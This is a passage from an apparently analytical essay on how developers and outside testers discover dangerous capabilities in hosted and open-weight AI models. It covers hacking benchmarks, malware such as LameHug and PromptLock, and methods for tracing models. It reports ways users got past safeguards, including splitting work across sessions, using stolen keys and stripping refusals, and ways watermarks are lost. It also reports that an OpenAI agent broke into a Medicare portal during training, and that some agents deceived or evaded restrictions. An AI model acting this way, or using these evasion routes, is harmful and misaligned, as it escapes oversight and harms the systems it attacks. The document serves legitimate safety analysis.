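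The bird flu case also shows how safeguards can keep a developer from learning what its models can do. The researcher was using weaker models because classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones, so the thousands of messages provided evidence only about the weaker models' abilities. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer learns what somebody wanted but not whether the model could have supplied it. The developer can find out by running the request with the safeguards off, but the evidence then comes from a new test, and the log serves only as a source of ideas for what to test.

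Hacking logs can be more conclusive, because the model often runs its own code and the result appears in the conversation. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, who used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. Claude examined the equipment's software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploit code and revised it until it worked on a copy in the group's lab. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in a month, and the group also confirmed several zero-days in a major security product.

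Anthropic reports that Claude sped up the group's work and that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. It doesn't compare these operations with earlier tests of the same models on similar tasks. If such tests had found the models incapable, this would be a clear example of logs exposing a missed capability. Without that comparison, readers can see that the capability was real but not whether it surprised the people who had tested for it.

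In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI described what it learned when outside developers first built products on its hosted language models, such as GPT-3. It wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most" and that it had found limitations in existing evaluations. OpenAI said deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have.

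That is evidence for a weaker version of premise 2. A developer that worries about the wrong kind of misuse will probably test the wrong tasks, and it can correct this by seeing how people actually use the model. But people can misuse a model in unexpected ways without using any unexpected ability. For example, a model that can write a persuasive news article can also write spam, so a developer surprised by the spam has misjudged how people would use the model more than what it can do.

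No developer in the biological and hacking cases described here has publicly shown that its logs overturned a negative test result. These cases are few and selected, so we can't conclude that such discoveries are rare. A developer that made one might fix the problem and say nothing, because disclosure would mean admitting that its tests had failed and might help attackers. For now, the case for premise 2 rests mainly on developers of hosted models being able to see the exchanges in which a missed capability would appear.

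### What stays out of the logs

Even this access has gaps. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the researchers who used it continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. Businesses often have good reasons to want this, since their requests may contain trade secrets or patients' details. An automatic filter can still block a dangerous request as it passes, but nobody can read the request later.

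Users can also split a project so that no single conversation looks alarming. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the job into smaller pieces. An investigator can reconstruct a project by linking the sessions, but needs a reason to look and a way to tell that the sessions belong to the same person.

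Stolen credentials make linking harder because an attacker's requests appear under other people's names. This makes comparing accounts, the great advantage of a hosted service, much less useful. One French-speaking hacker attacked political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker rotated between the keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic.

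Logs also miss work that users send to models outside the service. The chikungunya platform's developers built software that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Before releasing it, they ran a test that failed if any of the prohibited requests reached Claude. A Chinese defence researcher who was developing software to target air defences connected it to a model on an internal network while also using Claude. In such cases, the host may record the routine parts of a project while another model does the parts that would reveal a missed capability.

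The results of a user's work also often appear outside the logs. After the Yemeni group test-fired a rocket, it returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed, and Anthropic learned of the apparent failure from that question. If the rocket had flown well, the logs might have contained nothing about the test. The group had also built simulation software that worked offline without Claude. In biology, the decisive result comes from a laboratory, so a host may have a complete set of instructions on record and never learn whether they worked.

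### Eight weeks to find the Medicare breach

A developer can also miss what its own records contain. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model available only to its staff. The model ran as an agent, carrying out tasks through a series of actions such as browsing websites. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It then broke into another agency's portal, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

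That was early on 19 June in Australia and still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, about eight weeks later. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs and found the Medicare breach, along with unexpected activity on other Australian government sites.

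OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

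OpenAI's description of the breach also changed. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its public statement of 28 September, as IT-Online reports it, includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI seems to have needed more time to establish what the relevant records showed, even after finding them.

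In some ways, the conditions for discovering this breach were ideal. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it happened during the company's own training and evaluation, so no customer was hiding behind a reseller or splitting the work between accounts. OpenAI also kept enough records to reconstruct the agent's actions two months later. Yet it found the breach only after another incident prompted a search.

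The delay may not be typical of customer traffic, though. OpenAI ran this model without the full safeguards of its public products, and it may have watched internal runs less closely because it expected them to cause no harm outside the company. The breach is evidence of slow detection and not of a missed capability, since OpenAI has not said that its tests had found the model incapable of such a break-in. OpenAI was also slow to respond to an earlier warning. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed by late May that models under test had reached the open internet, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

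The fair way to judge what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights is therefore to compare publishing with hosting as companies actually do it. Hosting logs have gaps, some users deliberately avoid being logged, and staff may not read the important exchange for months. Even if the router model were hosted, its developer might overlook the criminal's conversation, much as OpenAI overlooked its agent's visit to the Medicare portal.

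But after the Hugging Face attack showed what OpenAI's agents could do, the company searched its old records and found a breach that neither it nor the Australian government had noticed. A company that hosts its model and keeps its logs could run the same kind of search after a router manufacturer's warning. If the weights were public, the search could cover hosted copies but not the criminal's machine.

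## Discovery by outside testers

If the weights were public, a router manufacturer could also download the model, connect a debugging tool and test it on its own products. The manufacturer would not need permission, and the developer could not close its account for requesting exploits. It could also retrain the model on old router flaws or record the model's internal activity during tests. A customer of a hosted service can do much less of this. If enough outsiders do this testing, they may find missed capabilities sooner than the developer would have in its logs, in which case the third premise of the argument about late correction would be false.

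### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Companies defended open weights in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot that came close to the leading American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time. The letter had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

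The companies compare AI with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which now supports most of the internet. They say its history shows that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

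For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, according to CBS News, so it used open-weight models instead.

The comparison with software is weaker for finding dangerous capabilities, because nobody can identify a capability by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can find a flaw by reading source code. Testers usually have to run the model on the right task with the right tools, and they can often do that with a hosted model too. Open weights also let them retrain the model, look inside it and keep testing after a host would have closed their account. How much open weights speed up discovery depends on whether testers do these things.

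In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei accepts much of the letter. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, and he denies that Anthropic has ever sought to ban them. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives biology as a counterexample, because he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

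Even if Amodei is right about all of this, outsiders could still find missed capabilities sooner in open-weight models than in closed ones. His objections concern who benefits from a capability and whether anyone can contain it, not how quickly people discover it. His remedy would reduce the number of missed capabilities but would not reveal those that remained after release. Both sides also have financial interests. The signatories include Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips for running models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

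### From release to published finding

Outside tests of three Chinese models in 2026 give some idea of how soon after release such testing happens. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. By 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported on separate security evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

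Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, before the weights were available.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights about 28 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which published Anthropic's evaluation on 29 September, dates CAISI's evaluation to 17 September. On 30 October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results from Irregular, an AI security research firm.

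| Model | Tester | Finding public | Time since weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Graphistry and Semgrep | By 25 June | 9 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July (completed 8 July) | 31 days (22 to completion) |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July (updated 12 August) | 4 days before the latest planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 17 September | About 20 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 29 September | About 32 days |
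| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | By 30 October | About 63 days at most |

Testers have their evidence before they publish it, so they made these findings earlier than the dates suggest. CAISI had its GLM-5.2 results at least nine days before the public did. Some findings stay private for much longer. UK AISI calls its GLM-5.2 study its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, but it had already been measuring that gap internally in models released from January to September 2025. If one of those internal tests had revealed a missed capability to officials who could act on it, that would have counted as a discovery even if nobody else heard about it.

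The fastest government assessment, of Kimi K3, appeared a week after the model's hosted release and did not need downloadable weights. But UK AISI and CAISI ran only a small selection of tests, which they attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they had to use one benchmark in place of the several they normally combine.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on servers it rented. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through Z.AI's service might have given different results, especially on safeguards. Running a private copy removes that uncertainty and lets a tester repeat the tests later on exactly the same model.

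CAISI could still test the hosted American models thoroughly because it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off. Ordinary customers don't get that access, so the extra freedom of open weights matters less to a government institute on good terms with developers than to a university laboratory or a router manufacturer.

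### What the testers measured

Much of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

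The table lists those results alongside results from two other tests. A control-flow hijack means taking control of which instructions a program runs next. The corporate network is a simulation with 32 steps between the first foothold and the final goal.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of progress signs (CAISI) | 21.4% | – | – | 57.2% |
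| ExploitBench, share of progress signs (UK AISI and CAISI) | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| ExploitBench, full exploits (Anthropic) | – | – | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 |
| Control-flow hijacks (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Corporate network, average step reached (UK AISI and CAISI) | 11 | 17 | – | – |

Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's test is not worse than Kimi K3's 32% in the government test. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

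On these two tests, GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access because of its hacking skill. Anthropic made 410 attempts with each model, which would be ten for each flaw, and one model succeeded 50 times and the other 56. On the 100 control-flow tasks, the results were 4% and 6%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, says Anthropic selected the control-flow tasks at random from an internal benchmark.

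The zeros in the table need more caution. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so GLM-5.2 could occasionally hijack a program and still have scored zero.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, is considering a stock-market listing and has called for regulation. A report of dangerous skills in a rival's freely available model could therefore serve it commercially. But the finding agrees with earlier reports. Z.AI had itself claimed large gains on ExploitBench, and CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

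Attacking the simulated corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from that run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. They caution that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

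Ten attempts were barely enough to show that Kimi K3 could complete the attack. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time, so another competent team could have run the same test and reported that the model never completed the attack.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a broader set of attacks modelled on real incidents, which required it to choose a path, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the two tests were not identical.

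Irregular also found that tests can exaggerate a capability. In a different exercise, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers explicitly prohibited it. Recognising an altered line does not show that a model can find a flaw in software it has never seen, and cutting off its internet access does not stop it from relying on memory.

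Anthropic's researchers avoided part of this problem by looking for previously unknown flaws, which a model can't have memorized. In one session with them, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. They also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. However, people took part in these sessions, so the results show what GLM-5.3 can do with expert help rather than alone.

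In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. That price may be more useful than a benchmark score to people deciding how urgently to patch their software.

### Whether outsiders found anything the developers had missed

GLM-5.3 received the most attention of the three, but it is not evidence that outsiders find missed capabilities, because Z.AI declared the capability first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI delayed releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. On the same day, Z.AI opened a disclosure site claiming that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular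 then checked, compared and extended Z.AI's claim.

CAISI notes that Z.AI had reported no hacking benchmark results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders supplied some of the first public measurements. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

Network defenders could learn something from this within a month of the weights' release. But Z.AI may have run hacking tests without publishing the results, so its silence does not establish that it had judged the capability absent. Calling this a missed capability would require knowing what Z.AI believed in June.

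CAISI did contradict Z.AI on one point, finding the model less capable than Z.AI had claimed. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark that CAISI had built. Outside testers are well placed to catch this kind of exaggeration because the developer has already named the ability to measure. A missed capability is harder to find because testers don't know which ability to test for.

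The three cases suggest only that when people already suspect a leading open-weight model can hack, competent outsiders can measure that ability and publish within weeks of the model's release. Brent and McKelvey's RAND study of Llama 3.1, which may describe a capability that really was missed, appeared almost eleven months after the weights were released.

### Which models and dangers get tested

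Testers concentrate on the most capable models. CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular and Anthropic all tested at least one of the two GLM models. This focus makes sense because dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first in leading models, but the many smaller models get far less scrutiny. A small model trained heavily on exploits might be more dangerous than its general ranking suggests, and a government institute would have little reason to examine it.

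Outside testers also concentrate on hacking. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 and Irregular's 13 scenarios covered only that. Other outside studies concern how models behave. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count from September of at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But a model can be deceptive without having any dangerous skill that its developer missed.

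CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them than the American models did. But the test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a confident wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one. CAISI also ran general science tests, including one based on olympiad problems, but these are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If GLM-5.2 had a missed biological capability, CAISI's published assessment would probably not have revealed it.

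Publishing a biological finding is also harder. People who test a model's hacking ability can use flaws that already have patches, and when they find a new flaw, they can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix before giving details. In biology, the details that would convince other experts could also help an attacker, and there is no equivalent of a patch. Testers can publish their conclusion and withhold the exchanges with the model, or show them only to a government, but then most other scientists can't check the result. CAISI keeps its biological questions private. Outside testers may therefore make biological discoveries that don't become public, which makes the published record a poor guide to how often they find anything.

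### Whether testers use the freedom that open weights give them

The companies' argument is strongest when outsiders do things to an open-weight model that a host would not allow. CAISI did little of this with GLM-5.2, which it tested only with the model's trained refusals intact. Irregular likewise used the official release of GLM-5.3.

For hacking, this restraint probably made little difference to the results. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. In biology, GLM-5.2 declined some of the questions, so refusals may have hidden some of its knowledge. Anthropic went further and weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3. The copy still performed most of its normal tasks, but weakening refusals adds no new skill.

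Public derivatives get even less attention than the official releases. CBS News searched Hugging Face using the usual term for copies with their refusals removed and found more than 8,000 models. Many are probably near-duplicates with the same skills as the original, so testing each one would waste effort. Derivatives trained further on hacking or biology are better targets, since testing them may show that inexpensive training can give a model a capability the developer had ruled out. A tester would first have to find them among thousands of harmless ones.

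Outside testers may also miss a capability because they lack a good prompt. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.AI for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Developers publish such prompts for abilities they want to advertise. They are unlikely to publish the best prompt for writing exploits, and they can't publish one for a capability they don't know about.

A tester has to return to an old model to find a later-method miss, but testers mostly come back to test the next model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets. Irregular then moved on to the successor, GLM-5.3, as CAISI did.

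Later studies still use GLM-5.2 as a baseline. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with it in July, and Anthropic reported its score beside GLM-5.3's in September. Such comparisons can produce surprises, but their purpose is to rank the newer model. To look for capabilities that only later methods could reveal, testers would need to retrain GLM-5.2 with the methods available in September and measure how far its scores rose. Anyone with the weights can do this, whereas outsiders testing a hosted model would need the developer to keep the old version available. This may be the clearest advantage of open weights for discovery, but these evaluations made little use of it.

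### Who pays and who answers

Outside testers do not need permission to test an open-weight model, but they still have to pay for the computing power. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on rented high-end chips that few university groups could afford for long. Smaller models and paid hosting services lower the cost, but a hosting service brings back some of the limits that testers would avoid by downloading the weights.

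Governments, a competitor and AI security companies paid for the largest evaluations. Governments can fund tests that have no commercial buyer, but they choose models partly for political reasons, and CAISI organises its charts around comparing the United States with China. A competitor has reason to test its rivals' models closely but less reason to report that it found nothing. Security companies gain attention from striking results. These motives lead to frequent tests of well-known models, but none of these funders has an obvious reason to spend months on a two-year-old model that has dropped out of the rankings.

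Developers' responses are hard to judge from outside, because a developer can read a report and change its next model without answering in public. Moonshot did not reply to Mindgard's warning or to CBS News when it asked about that warning. Mindgard's week of work exposed weak safeguards but did not establish that the dangerous instructions were accurate. Z.AI did not immediately comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times, but that may mean only that a reporter's deadline passed.

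A discovery can be useful even if the developer ignores it, as long as it reaches someone else who can act. Irregular advised organisations that use GLM-5.3 to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access. Anthropic's researchers found flaws in browsers, drivers and network devices, and the makers of those products can fix the flaws once they have the details, whatever Z.AI does.

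## Discovery through incidents, and tracing harm to a model

If no tester finds out that the router model can write exploits, the first sign may be a break-in. Suppose the criminal uses the exploit, written on a private machine, to take over several thousand office routers and read their traffic. For the break-in to reveal the model's capability, somebody has to notice the harm, suspect that the attacker used AI, work out which model it was and report it. The report then has to reach someone who can act.

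### From a break-in to a report

The routers keep working, so their owners may not notice anything wrong for months. Without logs of the criminal's request, investigators have nothing to work from until somebody notices.

A security company called in after the attack may recover the exploit, but model-written code can look just like human-written code. The company also has little reason to investigate who or what wrote it, because its customers want the flaw fixed and the patch is the same either way. Incident responders told Axios (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025) that most attackers still rely on phishing emails and stolen credentials, so AI is rarely the obvious explanation.

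If investigators suspect AI, they can ask hosting companies to search their logs for the exploit. When the criminal ran a private copy of the model, the best evidence is the criminal's own computer, which may hold both the weights and the conversation with the model. Police who seized it could learn as much as a host would from its logs, but they would have to find the criminal first.

The victims will probably tell the police, their insurer and the router manufacturer, none of whom has an obvious reason to contact an AI developer. If the criminal used a derivative model, it may also be unclear whether to contact the original developer or whoever modified it. Even a report that reaches the right organisation may not reach the right person. Moonshot never answered Mindgard's warning, and OpenAI's message about the Medicare breach sat in a tip-off inbox for a day and a half.

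Discovery requires every step to succeed, so it can be unlikely even when no single step is unlikely to succeed. But investigators can sometimes identify the model more easily, because some malicious software contains the name of the model it uses.

### LameHug and the hosted Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails impersonated ministry officials and carried malware that CERT-UA named LameHug. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA, describes a program that gathered information about the victim's computer and stole documents.

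The LameHug spyware carried written descriptions of what it needed, rather than the commands that ordinary spyware carries in its code. It sent these descriptions to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which generated the commands. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the requests went through Hugging Face's hosted service.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that CERT-UA published its findings on 17 July, a week after it learned of the first emails. Analysts could identify the model easily because the program had to specify which model to call and where. They were less sure who was behind the attack, which SSSCIP linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

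The host or its partners may also have had records of the requests, but the published accounts attribute the discovery to the reported emails and the malware itself, and apparently not to any host's logs. LameHug is therefore good evidence that calling a hosted model can expose which model an attacker used, but it provides no evidence that a host would have noticed.

Google writes that it identified APT28 using the malware, which it calls PromptSteal, in June 2025. Axios credits the Ukrainian government with the first discovery, in July. Both accounts could be right if Google kept its finding private until it published its report in November.

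LameHug did not reveal a missed capability. Alibaba had trained the model specifically to write code, and short commands for listing and copying files are very simple code. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations, so what was new was the design of the malware.

Calls to hosted models also give defenders something to search for. Google found another strain, PromptFlux, by scanning files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious software, for code that contacted its Gemini model. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a wider search by the security company SentinelOne. Their team searched a year of VirusTotal files for embedded prompts and API keys, the codes that identify a program's account to a hosted service. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. By looking for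 prompts and using language models to judge which were malicious, the team found previously unknown malware, including what may be the earliest known example of this type.

An attacker who runs the model privately needs no such key, but the malware may still contain prompts, as LameHug did. The criminal's router exploit would contain neither keys nor prompts, because the criminal used the model only before the attack began. Defenders can find malware that calls a model during an attack far more easily than malware that a model helped to write, so published cases probably overrepresent malware that calls a model.

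### PromptLock and the local copy of gpt-oss

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks or steals files and demands payment). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models OpenAI had released about three weeks earlier. The model ran locally, but ESET could identify it because the samples on VirusTotal specified which model to use.

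ESET could not tell who had made PromptLock. It knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the code, according to CyberScoop. The makers were researchers at New York University, who had uploaded their prototype during testing without marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts the correction two days after the announcement, while ESET dated its update 3 September. ESET learned who had made PromptLock because the researchers came forward, which criminals would have had no reason to do.

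When ESET announced PromptLock, it called the program a proof of concept and said that it had not seen it in actual attacks. Some reports exaggerate ESET's mistake. iTnews writes that ESET took the files for functional ransomware from malicious actors, and Infosecurity Magazine says ESET initially believed they were criminal malware. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the prototype as a possible source of future harm because it had not caused any harm.

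The researchers' paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), concludes that such attacks are viable "even with modest open-weight models". OpenAI reported the same month that gpt-oss had not reached its High threshold for hacking, but the two findings come from different tasks. OpenAI tested whether the model could solve hacking puzzles and break into simulated networks. PromptLock worked on a computer where it was already running, and its fixed prompts split the job into small tasks such as sorting documents and writing short scripts. The researchers left out spreading to other computers, surviving removal and advanced ways of avoiding detection.

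A model can do all of those small tasks and still fail OpenAI's tests, so PromptLock doesn't show that the tests were wrong. It could point to a judgement miss if OpenAI had considered these ordinary skills harmless in combination, but there is no evidence that it did. The prototype mainly put known coding skills to a new use.

### Image models and child abuse imagery

Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery is easier to notice than a silent break-in, because offenders share it and specialist organisations search for it. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, on 22 August 2022. Ten months later, in June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff of the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn described in *Generative ML and CSAM* how offenders were using such models.

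The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds and removes abuse imagery, published a larger investigation in October 2023, fourteen months after the release. Its analysts found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They examined about 11,000 of these and judged that nearly 3,000 broke UK law.

The ten and fourteen months run from release to publication, so they are upper limits on how long these organisations took to learn of the abuse. Part of the delay was also because offenders needed time to adopt and modify the models.

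Investigators could identify the tools without usage logs because offenders discussed them openly with one another. A criminal who works alone and tells nobody leaves no such evidence. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. Casper and colleagues, drawing on later work by the IWF and others, write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

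Stability AI had foreseen at least some of this misuse. Its licence prohibited using the model to exploit or harm minors, and the release included a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off. The company may have underestimated how realistic the images would become after cheap modifications, but no published test shows that it had concluded the model lacked this capability. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests in the technical report for the early Stable Diffusion models, though they caution that developers may not report all their work. On this evidence, the case is closer to a failed safeguard than to a missed capability.

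A related discovery took until December 2023, when Thiel reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data, included more than 1,000 links to confirmed abuse images. He could check because the list was public. The model's weights alone would not have let him do this, so open data deserves more credit for the discovery than open weights.

### Tracing a model that nobody has named

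LameHug and PromptLock contained the names of their models, and offenders named the image tools. When no name is available, investigators need technical evidence to identify the model, and the methods they can use depend on what material they have.

| Method | What investigators need | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Output watermark | Text or images from the model | Generating without the watermarking software, or rewriting the output |
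| Secret response built into the model | A way to send prompts to the suspect model | Further training, compression or merging |
| Hidden pattern in the weights | The suspect model's weights | Distillation, or several modifications combined |
| Ancestry inference | Weights of the suspect model and its possible parents | Merging, distillation or deliberate disguise |

A common text watermark influences which words a language model chooses. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the preceding text and a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. In ordinary text, about half the tokens should be favoured. In a passage of *n* tokens, chance variation around *n*/2 has a standard deviation of √*n*/2, or about 7 for 200 tokens. If a detector finds 140 favoured tokens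 in a 200-token passage instead of the expected 100, the excess is more than five standard deviations, and chance would produce it less than once in ten million passages.

This is strong evidence for a hosted model, where the company controls the software that chooses the words. Someone with the weights can run the model without that software, as Casper and colleagues point out. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to train the watermark into the weights if they want it to survive.

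Developers can also fingerprint the model by training it to give a rare response to a secret prompt, or add a faint numerical pattern to its weights. These marks help investigators recognise a copy of the model, but they don't appear in exploits the model writes.

Casper and colleagues report that further training, quantization, pruning and merging can each make current output watermarks undetectable. Further training changes the weights and can overwrite a watermark. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, can round away a faint pattern. Pruning removes some weights, and merging averages the weights of several models, which dilutes any pattern each one carried. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model on a cheaper computer, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Some patterns hidden in the weights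 resist deliberate removal better, but researchers have no standard test of how well they survive several modifications in a row.

Ancestry inference can link a model to its parent without any mark. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay measurably closer to its parent's than an independently trained model's would be. Researchers have used this similarity to test whether two models are related and to reconstruct family trees from weights alone. Most methods assume a single parent, but merged models have several. Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, can pass on a skill without copying any weights. Casper and colleagues mention one recent method that works without access to the weights and may help with this problem.

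They also warn that mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons. An investigation is a smaller task, because police could compare one suspect model with a few dozen well-known base models with little effort. If police searched more widely, false matches would become a problem. A test that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about ten false matches among 1,000 candidates.

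Tse and colleagues argue that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution. But adoption seems low. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the reports for the ten language-model families and six image and video models they examined.

None of the methods would help much with the router attack. The investigators would have only the exploit, so they would need a watermark in the model's output to trace it, and the criminal had no reason to run the software that adds one. Code is also hard to watermark, because its strict grammar often leaves only one reasonable next token. The methods become useful once police seize the criminal's machine or somebody uploads a suspicious derivative.

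### What the law asks of a developer that cannot see

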